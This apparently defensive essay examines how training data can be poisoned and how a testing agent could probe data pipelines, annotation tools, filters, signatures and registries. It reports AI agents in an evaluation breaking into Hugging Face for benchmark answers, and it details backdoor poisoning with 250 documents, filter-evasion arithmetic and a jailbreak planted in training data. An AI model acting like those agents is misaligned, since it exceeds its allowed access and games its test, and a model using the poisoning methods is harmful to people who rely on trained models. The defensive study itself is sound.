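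A safeguard against unreviewed code can fail if it runs separately from the step that loads the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that the security firm Zafran found in diffusers, a library downloaded about seven million times a month. The library checked a downloaded model for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so it could run code that the check had never examined. The fix moved the check to the loading step. These flaws affected models, but a dataset loader that runs code other than what it inspected would have the same problem.

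Companies may be leaving these workers out of their tests. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that dataset-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing. This is one practitioner's opinion. But even permission reviews would miss this kind of flaw, because every policy involved can be correct.

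To test a worker, the agent first finds out which formats it opens, which account it uses, which secrets it holds and which other systems it can contact. It then gives a copy of the worker a harmless file that, if executed, only leaves a note in an agreed place. The copy should run the real software with worthless credentials, because a successful test exposes whatever the copy holds. If the note appears, anyone who can upload a record can also run code on the worker. A missing note shows only that this worker did not execute this file.

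A company can reduce the risk by accepting only formats that hold plain data. It can also limit the damage by giving each worker short-lived credentials, write access to only one folder and no route to the internal network. The agent can test those limits separately by starting with a worker's account and checking what it can reach.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI evaluation began with this kind of worker. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other people upload, and its workers open and convert the datasets. The company published a first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

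The agents got in by submitting a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the program that loads datasets. One flaw let the dataset name files on the worker's own disk as part of its data, and the worker returned their contents, including its secrets and source code. The other, in a configuration template, let the agents run code on the worker. The company had a list of web addresses from which a dataset could load files. According to Elastic, this list stopped earlier attempts to reach the cloud provider's internal services through the worker. But the list covered only remote addresses, as the IT firm noze explains in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the agents switched to local files.

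The agents used the worker to take over the machine it ran on, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still obtained one secret object containing 136 keys. They also read an internal database and a few source-code repositories, and gained some write permissions.

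Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's daily figures place about 12,700 of them on or after 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. An agent that can try thousands of actions over a weekend can succeed despite a high failure rate, so a company that counts only blocked attempts could get a misleading impression of its defences.

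Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the cybersecurity benchmarks they were trying to solve. The agents also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. A review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that the agents extracted three partial datasets, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Both figures could be right, since the agents may have opened five datasets and copied parts of three. Either way, the incident was mainly a breach of confidentiality.

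### "No evidence of tampering"

The 16 July disclosure reaches two conclusions of different strength. It describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that the platform hosts), it says only that the company found no evidence of tampering. Later accounts of the timeline explain some of the checks behind these conclusions:

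| What the agents might have changed | What Hugging Face examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and packages | Their digests, against the expected values | All matched |
| Source code | Commits, branches and automated workflows | No unauthorised change |
| Internal database | Activity from the machines it investigated | Reads, but no writes |

The digest comparison is the best evidence here, because an altered package would have failed it whether or not the agents left a trace in a log. Like any manifest check, it is reliable only if someone kept the expected digests where the agents could not change them. The database finding is narrower. noze writes that the agents never wrote to the database, whereas *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face found no write from the machines it examined. The second wording is safer because it allows for writes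 from machines that nobody examined.

Neither account reports a digest comparison for the public datasets, which matter most to anyone who trains on them. If the finding about datasets depends on the reconstructed actions, it also depends on how complete the logs are. Hugging Face recovered part of the record from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, then matched it with its own record. The agents had also encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encryption. A search can therefore miss most of the evidence even when the logs contain it.

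SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that an outside threat-intelligence team retrieved 510 files from two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used as storage. Anyone with an account can create a repository there, and doing so does not alter anyone else's data. These files could have reached a training job only if a developer had collected them and the developer's filter had let them through.

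The absence of tampering is also weak evidence about whether tampering was possible. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive call the agents made to the cloud platform was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The agents were looking for benchmark answers and had no apparent reason to change other people's datasets. Someone who wanted to change them might have used the same access differently. According to noze, the agents had write access to source code, but the review found no unauthorised change to it. Its account leaves it unclear whether the agents could also have written to other users' datasets.

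The replies to the dry runs could help settle part of this, because a dry-run reply normally shows whether the caller has the necessary permission. Hugging Face could also recreate the agents' permissions and use them to try to change a harmless dataset of its own. If the write succeeded, the agents could have tampered with data, whether or not they did.

To find out whether anyone altered its public datasets, the company could compare them with digests recorded before 9 July and kept outside the affected systems. Many datasets change for ordinary reasons, so their owners would have to explain any differences. A comparison made afterwards would still miss a file that someone had altered and then restored. The agents were inside the systems for about two and a half days, so a weekly re-hashing job would have had roughly a 36% chance of running in that time.

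The case is good evidence for the reachability claim, which concerns a step before the write stage. It shows that agents can start with an uploaded dataset and reach the internal systems of a company that stores and processes datasets for others. Because it is a single case from an evaluation with reduced safeguards, it can't be used to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. It also doesn't show that a changed record entered anyone's training job. Acceptance, selection and loading happen in the pipelines of the developers who download the datasets, and Hugging Face's investigators could not observe those stages.

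## Annotation platforms and data that enters with permission

A contractor at the router company cannot write to the storage bucket directly, but the filter relies on the labels that contractors choose. Someone who can change labels in the annotation tool can therefore get bad advice past the filter without a storage credential.

### What an agent can test

An annotation platform shows records to people and stores their judgements. It has accounts for labellers, reviewers and administrators, and it groups records into projects. A role may cover every project or only specific ones, and Labelbox's *roles and permissions*, the documentation of a commercial platform, describes both kinds. Within a project, a task queue assigns records to labellers, and a reviewer may check the results. The platform imports records and exports labels, often through a storage link, which is a saved connection to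 the customer's bucket with its own credentials.

| Part | What the agent tries, using its own test records | Result that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Raise its role from labeller to administrator | The account gains rights that nobody granted |
| Projects | Change a label in a project it does not belong to | The other project's label changes |
| Task queue | Pick its own records, or label one assigned to someone else | A labeller can target particular records |
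| Review | Change a label after a reviewer has approved it | The new label still counts as approved |
| Import | Bring in a file that belongs to another user | A record enters that the project's manager did not choose |
| Export | Replace an exported file before the filter reads it | The filter accepts the replacement |
| Storage link | Reach files outside the project through the platform | The platform reads or writes them on the agent's behalf |

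Most of these tests need two accounts. To test access across projects, the company creates two practice projects with one account in each. The agent logs in to the first project and tries to read, change and delete a label in the second. It tries each action separately because a platform may check permissions for one action but not another. A separate program then uses the second account to check the label. If a vendor hosts the platform, the company can authorise tests only on its own projects, and it needs the vendor's consent for any test that might reach another customer's data.

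In the review test, the platform may refuse the change, accept it and send the record back to the reviewer, or accept it and leave the record marked as approved. In the last case the labeller has bypassed the review, but even that may not be a fault. According to *User management*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source tool Label Studio, every member of the open-source edition has administrator rights, so a contractor who changes an approved label there is doing only what the software allows. The agent can prove that the change works, but to prevent it the company would have to change editions or check labels outside the tool. HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions* describes the paid edition, where managers control only the projects and workspaces assigned to them.

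Exported labels are vulnerable while they sit in storage before the filter reads them. If the tool writes its labels to the bucket at six in the evening and the filter starts at midnight, anyone with write access to the bucket has six hours to swap the file. To test this, the agent exports a batch of test labels, changes one of them in the exported file, and checks whether the filter detects the change. The filter will detect it only if something recorded a digest of the file at export and the filter compares the file against that digest.

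### Published vulnerabilities in two annotation tools

Nine published vulnerabilities from 2024 to 2026 show how these parts have failed. Five are in Label Studio and four are in CVAT (Computer Vision Annotation Tool), which is also open source.

The most common fault is a missing ownership check. The platform confirms that a user may perform an action but not that the record belongs to that user. The clearest example is *CVE-2026-76073* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. In Label Studio up to version 1.23.0, any logged-in user could read, change or delete the annotations of other organisations on the same installation. The code that handled tasks checked the user's organisation, but the neighbouring code that handled annotations did not. An agent with access to the source code can look for such inconsistencies by comparing functions that should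 apply the same rule.

Other missing checks exposed data without letting anyone change a label. In OSV's *CVE-2026-85211* (2026), Label Studio's storage links gave users access to other customers' files. *CVE-2025-49135*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in CVAT's import of project backups that let users create a project from someone else's uploaded file if they knew its name. CVAT also let ordinary workers view and cancel other users' requests for automatic annotation, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73221* (2026). Cancelling a request might leave records unlabelled, but it doesn't mislabel them.

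Vulnerabilities in two annotation platforms let users gain more power than their role allowed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23526* (2026) reports that CVAT users with staff status could make themselves superusers, with full access to the installation's data. In Label Studio up to version 1.22.0, a user could take over other people's accounts by combining a script-injection flaw with a missing check on user profiles. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1502* (2026) credits "DCODX-AI" with finding and combining the two flaws, and adds that someone confirmed the result manually. The name suggests an AI tool, although the entry doesn't explain what it is. If it is one, automated testing found an integrity weakness in an annotation platform, and a person checked the finding before publication.

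NVD's *CVE-2024-47172* (2024) describes a flaw in CVAT that let anyone with an account change the default source and target storage of any project or task. Changing the target could send a project's labels to the wrong place. Changing the source matters more to the reachability claim, because the next import might then bring in files the attacker had prepared.

The remaining two flaws mainly threaten secrecy. They let users make Label Studio's server send requests to internal systems that the users could not reach themselves. In OSV's *CVE-2026-85179*, the tool failed to check the addresses it sends notifications to. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72560* (2026), a protection for imports from web addresses was off by default.

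So four of the nine would have let someone change labels, take control of an account that can, or redirect a project's data. Except for the staff flaw in CVAT, the attacker needed no more than an ordinary account. The router company gives every contractor such an account, so relying mainly on the login page would not protect the tool from them.

A scanner can find all nine flaws today by checking the installed version. But the staff flaw affected every CVAT version from 1.0.0 to 2.54.0, and a scan during most of that period would have missed it. An agent that tests the tool's behaviour could have found it earlier. Such an agent can also find flaws in a company's in-house labelling tool, for which nobody publishes vulnerabilities. None of the nine entries shows that anyone used the flaw to change training labels.

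### How much 48 labels can change

Someone with access to the labels may not need to change many. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle by sound. The dataset, MELAUDIS, contains about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne. Dahme changed 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, from "truck" to "car". The resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as for a model trained on the original labels.

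The figure of 0.5% makes the attack look smaller than it was. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so Dahme had relabelled roughly a quarter of them. Rarity also explains why the damage is hard to see in the overall score. If a fraction β of the test recordings belong to one class and the attack affects only that class, then even a complete failure on it can lower accuracy by at most β:

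ΔAccuracy ≤ β

Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so overall accuracy could fall by at most 2.7 percentage points. Someone who looked at the accuracy for trucks alone would see the failure immediately, and Dahme recommends checking each class separately.

Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. A model that labelled every recording "car" would score about 84%, so 87.6% is not a strong starting point. If the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by more than two points, but accuracy did not change. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks, for example as buses, or other classes improved by chance. The experiment's highest setting also changes 192 truck labels, although the training set contains only 182 trucks. Dahme acknowledges testing only one compact model and says that the small number of trucks partly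 explains the high success rate. These problems don't affect the general point that an overall score can hide a failure in a rare class, which follows from the arithmetic.

Dahme also assumed an attacker who can write to any unsigned stage of the pipeline, such as an annotation file, and did not test whether anyone could obtain that access on a real system. An infrastructure test can check this. At the router company, it would show whether a contractor can edit the exported label file, and Dahme's experiment indicates what might happen if one can.

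As a defence, Dahme proposes that each stage sign its output so that the next one can detect any change. This would catch someone who edits the file after export, but not a labeller who marked 48 trucks as cars, because the platform would sign those labels too. Dahme's examples of attackers include a compromised annotation vendor, which could sign its own false labels.

### When no access control fails

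The main limit of infrastructure testing is that it cannot detect a labeller who deliberately submits false labels. The company gave that person an account, asked for a judgement and stored the answer. Every permission worked as intended, so a testing agent has nothing to report, even if it tests everything it can reach.

The same applies to other people who supply data with permission. A vendor can deliver poisoned records under its contract, an employee whose job is to correct the data can enter wrong corrections, and anyone can publish a web page that a developer's crawler will later collect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text planted a way for users to bypass the model's safety guardrails. Publishing text in one's own repository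 requires no break-in. If a product learns from its users, they can also coax bad answers out of it and then reward them with a thumbs-up.

Some of these records don't count as tampered samples because the people who supplied them had permission to. The distinction helps in deciding which control to repair, but the model learns from the record either way. Even if a test correctly shows that no tampered sample can reach training, a company would be wrong to conclude that no poisoned data can.

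Reviewing more labels is of limited help in detecting deliberate mislabelling. Suppose a contractor at the router company deliberately mislabels 48 answers and a reviewer checks a random tenth of all labels. The chance that the reviewer misses all 48 is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. The reviewer will almost certainly see some of them, but a wrong label looks the same whether the contractor was dishonest or tired. If the contractor labelled 2,000 answers that month, 48 bad ones amount to an error rate of 2.4%, which might not stand out. The reviewer would have to notice a pattern in the errors, such as all of them concerning one firmware version.

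An infrastructure test can still check the limits on what each person may do. If the task queue assigns records at random, a dishonest contractor cannot collect all the questions about that firmware version. The agent can test this limit by trying to skip tasks until the wanted ones appear. If the company asks two contractors to label each record independently, the agent can test whether one person can open two accounts or see the other's answer first. For the feedback data that shapes a model's behaviour, OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes, and an agent can try to perform all three from one account. These controls limit how much harm one person can do with permission, but they do not detect dishonest labels.

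### When a listed address serves something new

Image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions are harder to classify. Many large datasets take this form, and each user downloads the images separately. A user who downloads an image two years after the list was compiled may get a different one from the one the compiler saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls deliberate use of this difference "split-view poisoning".

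The method requires no intrusion, because domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and decide what the old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, but returned no images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

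They also simulated the effect on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images from LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. When they searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this, they found no malicious case.

It can be unclear whether a replaced image counts as a tampered sample. The new owner of a domain may publish anything there, and the user's program has permission to download it, but the compiler of the dataset never chose that image. Without a digest, the program has no rule for rejecting the replacement. In practice, the compiler can settle the question by including a digest for each image in the list, which records the bytes the compiler accepted. An image that doesn't match its digest is then an unauthorised change, and the program can reject it.

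Some of this has changed since Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem. According to a later version of their paper, six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended, and the researchers supplied a patch that lets the most popular download program verify digests. But three large datasets published after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still came without digests. Digests also help only if the download program checks them, and nearly all the programs used to download two older collections of face images ignore the digests provided.

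Strict checking also rejects harmless changes, which may explain the slow uptake. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its digest without changing what it shows. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images differed from the originals by the researchers' measure of similarity. A check on exact bytes would have rejected at least those images, or 45% of the dataset, though none of the changed sites that the researchers sampled appeared malicious. A company can avoid this problem by storing its own copy when it collects the data, if it has the space and the legal right to do so.

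An agent can test this control directly. The company puts an image or a text file at an address it owns, adds the address and digest to a practice list, and lets the agent replace the file before the pipeline downloads it. If the pipeline stores the replacement, the digest check is missing or switched off.

The other attack in the paper depends on timing. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Someone who adds false text to a page just before the copying program reaches it can get that text into the published copy, where it stays after volunteers repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying pages in random order, or waiting before publication so that the copy can include corrections.

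The router company has the same weakness if its collector runs at the same time every night. A customer can post bad advice a few minutes before the run, and the collector will have copied it by the time a moderator deletes it in the morning. The agent can test for this by posting a harmless message, having a moderator delete it after the collector runs, and checking whether the copy in the bucket disappears too.

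### About 250 poisoned documents

All these routes let an outsider control only a small fraction of the training set. Until recently, that seemed reassuring, because researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which becomes an enormous amount of text as datasets grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on some 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a few hundred random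 tokens.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

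The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in two further experiments. The first continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. The second fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This second experiment is the closest to the situation of the router company, which also trains an existing model further on its own data. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, but that nobody has studied closely how practical such an attack would be.

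The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training. More complicated behaviour, such as acting maliciously only in certain situations, may require more documents. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies disagree about this. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They therefore say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, so the experiments assume the reachability claim is true.

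Even with these limits, the fact that outsiders control only a small share of the training data is no longer a good argument for safety. If they control 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, they control 260 million tokens. That is enough for about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or roughly 600 times the number they needed. Adding clean data would lower the percentage without removing any poisoned documents. Percentages can mislead for labels too. In Dahme's experiment, 0.5% of all the labels amounted to a quarter of the truck labels.

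Spot checks also help little at this scale. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a set of 260 billion tokens contains roughly 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

### What a filter has to catch

Filtering every document automatically is the obvious alternative. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate such a filter would have to be. They take 250 documents as the number that must survive and assume that each has 1,150 tokens. If the filter catches a fraction c of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant this many:

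N = 250 / (1 − c)

For a filter that catches 99.9%, N is 250,000 documents, or about 287 million tokens. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, of which the planted text would be only 0.00029%. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs a tenth as much, about 29 million tokens.

The result depends heavily on assumptions, as a few variations show:

| Case | Documents to plant | Tokens |
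|---|---|---|
| Filter catches 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million |
| Filter catches 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million |
| 99.9%, with 1,680 tokens per document | 250,000 | 420 million |
| 99.9%, with a 95% chance that at least 250 survive | About 277,000 | About 318 million |
| 99.9%, but only half the surviving documents enter the dataset version | 500,000 | 575 million |
| Attacker can write documents that always pass | 250 | 287,500 |

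The boldest assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. They found no upward trend in the number of documents needed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A 5-trillion-parameter model could still need more, or it could need fewer if larger models learn from fewer examples.

The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent and equally likely for every document. But documents written for one attack tend to resemble each other. A filter that detects the trigger phrase may remove all 250,000, and one that removes near-duplicates may do so without detecting anything harmful. If the filter misses this kind of document, the whole batch may get through, though the attacker didn't need most of it. The figure of 287 million is an average, and individual cases may be far from it.

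Banerjee and Aarne note that they also assume the filter never removes a clean document. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens would contain about 87 billion documents of 1,150 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents would discard about 870 million of them along with the 250,000 poisoned ones. Only about one flagged document in 3,500 would be poisoned, so people could not realistically check the filter's decisions by reading what it removed.

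How hard it is to supply 250,000 documents depends on who is supplying them. A customer of the router company could not post that many messages on its forum without a moderator noticing. Someone who generates web pages automatically might manage it, and a vendor that delivers millions of records would have little trouble.

Anyone who can learn how the filter works has a much easier task. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, an attack whose poisoned examples got past a language model acting as the filter, even after the researchers had told that model exactly how the attack worked. Most attackers will have to experiment, so they need a way to see what the filter accepts. In an infrastructure test, the agent can look for such access by checking whether a contractor's account can read the filter's code, run the filter on records of the contractor's choosing, or see in the annotation tool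 which of the previous day's answers the filter dropped.

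## Artifact signing and registry access

The router company's manifest offers no protection against the data engineer, who can rewrite it along with the data. A digital signature protects against such tampering if the engineer cannot produce one and the training job checks it.

### How the release job signs a version

A digital signature requires a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. For version 12 of the router company's dataset, it would work like this:

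1. The release job computes a digest of every file and lists the digests in the manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with its private key, so that one signature covers all the files.
3. It saves the signature in a separate file beside the data.
4. The training job recomputes the digests from the files it receives and compares them with the manifest.
5. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that this key belongs to the release job.

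The last check, confirming who signed the data, is easy to leave out. Someone who replaces the data can sign the replacement with their own key, and the signature will still verify. The training job therefore needs the expected signer's identity in advance. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists a bare key, which has no name attached, among the signing options. IBM, which signs some of its published models, tells users to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM address.

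Private keys are a burden because someone has to keep them safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets the signer log in with an existing account instead. It issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to the account, and a public log records the signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checks a model by naming the account that should have signed it and that account's login provider. A company that watches the log can also spot signatures that someone else made under its account, though only after they have been made.

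### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone able to act as the named identity signed a manifest containing these digests. If the files match the digests, they are the files that person or program signed. The signature does not prove that the records are accurate, that the version is current, or that the identity's owner signed the manifest, since someone else could have stolen the key.

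If someone tampers with a record before the release job signs the dataset version, the record still receives a valid signature and a matching digest in the manifest. Of the four stages, a signature can make only loading less likely, and only for changes made after signing.

The same gap exists between published models and the copies that people run. Developers may sign a model's original weights, but many users download a compressed copy that someone else made. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can validly sign an altered copy. The signature identifies the converter but does not connect the copy to the original.

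An attacker can also change files that the manifest leaves out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack on deployments that sign the model weights or packaged software but not the templates and configuration files around them. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use would prevent the attack. At the router company, the unsigned file might be a settings file with the mixing proportions or a loader script stored beside the data. The agent can test for this gap by adding an unlisted file to a practice version. A check that covers only the files listed in the manifest will not detect the extra one.

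### Provenance attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. A provenance attestation records how a job produced the artifact, including the inputs, code and settings. in-toto, an open framework, defines a common format for such statements. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that the innermost layer names the artifacts and their digests, an envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. OpenSSF's signing software uses the same layers, according to its documentation, *Model Signing*.

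At the router company, the platform that runs the filter could record digests of the filter's code, the raw files it read and the clean files it wrote. The platform would sign this record, and the release job would check it before accepting the clean files. The release job's platform would then sign a similar record for the dataset version.

The platform signs the statement because, if the filter signed it, anyone who took over the filter could write a false statement and sign it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines that companies can adopt in steps, grades provenance partly by how hard it is for the job itself to forge.

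Attestations would stop the support analyst who can use the rerun role to put a record in the clean folder. The filter never produced that record, so no attestation from the filter's platform would contain its digest, and the release job could reject it. Attestations would not stop a thief with the collector's key, because the filter would treat the altered thread as ordinary input and the attestation would correctly record the thread's digest. The company could at least use that attestation afterwards to look up which dataset versions drew on the altered thread. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of this kind, covering what data a developer used and where it came from.

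An attestation is only a claim by whoever signed it. A second party can check the claim by rerunning the job on the recorded inputs and comparing the digests. Liu and Tsai tried this with compressed language models. Of 198 popular repositories, none recorded the software environment that had produced the files. For four repositories that disclosed most of the other inputs, the researchers could not reproduce any of the main files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly.

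The router company's release job takes a random half of the clean forum records, so a rerun would produce a different version unless the attestation included the random seed. Even an exact match would show only that the release job didn't tamper with the records, because records tampered with before that step would also produce a match.

### Which standards cover datasets

Most of the main standards come from software distribution, but several also work for datasets because they handle a dataset as a set of files. One of them, The Update Framework (TUF), covers how a client determines which version of a file it should have.

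| Standard | What it provides | Use with datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | One signature over a list of files | The list may include datasets |
| Sigstore | Certificates tied to accounts, and a public log | Can sign any file |
| in-toto | A format for signed claims about artifacts | Can describe any file |
| SLSA | Graded requirements for producing software | By analogy, with the release job as the software build |
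| TUF | Rules against serving outdated files | Can distribute any file |

The model-signing project has only recently begun to cover datasets, which Google (2025) still described as a future extension in April 2025. The specification published that June allows datasets in a signed bundle, and a talk at the scientific software conference SciPy (2025) proposed a single manifest for models, datasets and related files. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that Sigstore's signatures on models do not cover the provenance of training data. The objection holds even when a bundle includes a dataset, because a list of digests does not record who collected the data or how.

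The C2PA standard, designed mainly for photographs and video, can also be used for datasets. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains that the signed manifest of an unpacked dataset can list the compressed file as an "ingredient", so a user can confirm that the unpacked data came from a compressed file they trust.

### How many published artifacts carry a signature

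Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models or datasets for 2025 or 2026. The best earlier figure comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which examined 2.02 million commits, or recorded changes, to Hugging Face repositories in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These numbers predate OpenSSF's format and count signatures on changes, not on finished models, so they may be a poor guide to current practice. For example, NVIDIA says it now signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue.

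Signing seems to depend largely on whether a registry requires it. In the same study, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a registry of Java software that requires signatures, had them. On Docker Hub, which hosts container images and does not require signatures, 1.0% of named versions had them.

More recent counts exist for source code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, without limiting the count to valid ones. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) checked validity and found correct signatures on 33.27% of about 869,000 commits, but on only 9.65% of those that users had pushed themselves.

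The router company trains an existing model further, so it has to import at least one outside artifact, which may well be unsigned. It could copy the model into its own registry, review it and sign the copy, but the signature would prove only that the company had accepted those bytes. The company probably couldn't trace the model's training data either. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets.

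### Dataset, container and model registries

A company may run several registries, or one service may hold several kinds of artifact. Hugging Face keeps models, datasets and applications in separate types of repository, as *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes. The agent has to test write access to each type separately because the consequences of having it differ.

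Write access to a dataset registry bears directly on the reachability claim, because only the loading stage comes after the registry. But "write access" covers several permissions. If a training job's settings specify version 12, an account that can only publish version 13 will not affect the job, but an account that can overwrite version 12's files, or make the number 12 refer to other files, can change what the job receives.

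The registry's permissions may not determine who can replace a model, because the files usually sit in ordinary storage behind it. *Becoming the trainer* describes an attack that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM carried out for a client. An account with read-only access to a model registry could still replace a registered model, because it could write to the underlying storage. The router company's data engineer has the same kind of access, and an agent that tested only the registry's interface would miss this route.

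A container registry holds images, which are bundles of a program and the libraries it needs. The training job and the filter both run from such images. Someone who replaces the training image controls the code that reads the data, and could make it skip the signature check or add records to a batch after the check has passed. Changing stored source code can have the same effect. Hawkins describes how a change to a project's repository ran on a training machine because the training environment fetched the latest code automatically.

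To test the container route, the agent can publish a practice image that only writes a note when it starts. If the note appears under the training job's account, the agent has shown that it can run code there. It has not yet shown that it can change a batch, but it would face few obstacles, because the same program assembles the batches.

A registry of finished models comes after training, so write access to it usually has no bearing on the claim. It starts to matter if a later training job uses what is stored there, which can happen in different ways:

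- The job may start from a stored model. A hidden behaviour in that model could carry over into the new one, but no tampered sample enters a batch, so the reachability claim does not cover it.
- The job may learn from a stored model's output, for example when a model writes practice answers or labels records. An altered model then produces altered records. It seems right to count these as tampered samples, because nobody authorised the model that wrote them.
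- The stored file may run code when a program opens it, as Python's pickle format allows. Hawkins's team placed code in registered models in this way. If a training job opens such a file, whoever altered it gains the same control as someone who replaced the container image.

The first case applies to the router company because the company starts from an existing model. If someone swapped that model, the assistant could give customers bad advice even though nobody had tampered with its training data.

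### Testing the training job's check

Signing does not protect the training data unless the training job checks signatures. This is true even if the agent tests the signing service and finds that only the release job can obtain a signature, the private key is safe and the log is complete. Without the check, the data engineer can edit a file in version 12 and the job will read it, even though the old signature no longer matches.

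The mismatch is a realistic worry. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that some producers now sign their models but users still have to check downloads manually. He studied KServe, a platform that runs finished models, and has proposed an automatic check for it. Much of his reasoning also applies to training jobs, because they too download large files when they start.

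Checking a file elsewhere does not replace checking it where it is received. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, in which signatures tied each model to its author. This protects users from an impostor's upload, but not from someone who alters the file after it leaves the site. Kubernetes, the system on which KServe runs, can check a container image's digest or signature before the container starts, and the same system then fetches the image. That check does not cover files that a program downloads for itself. Kliukovkin concludes that in that case the check has to happen where the files arrive.

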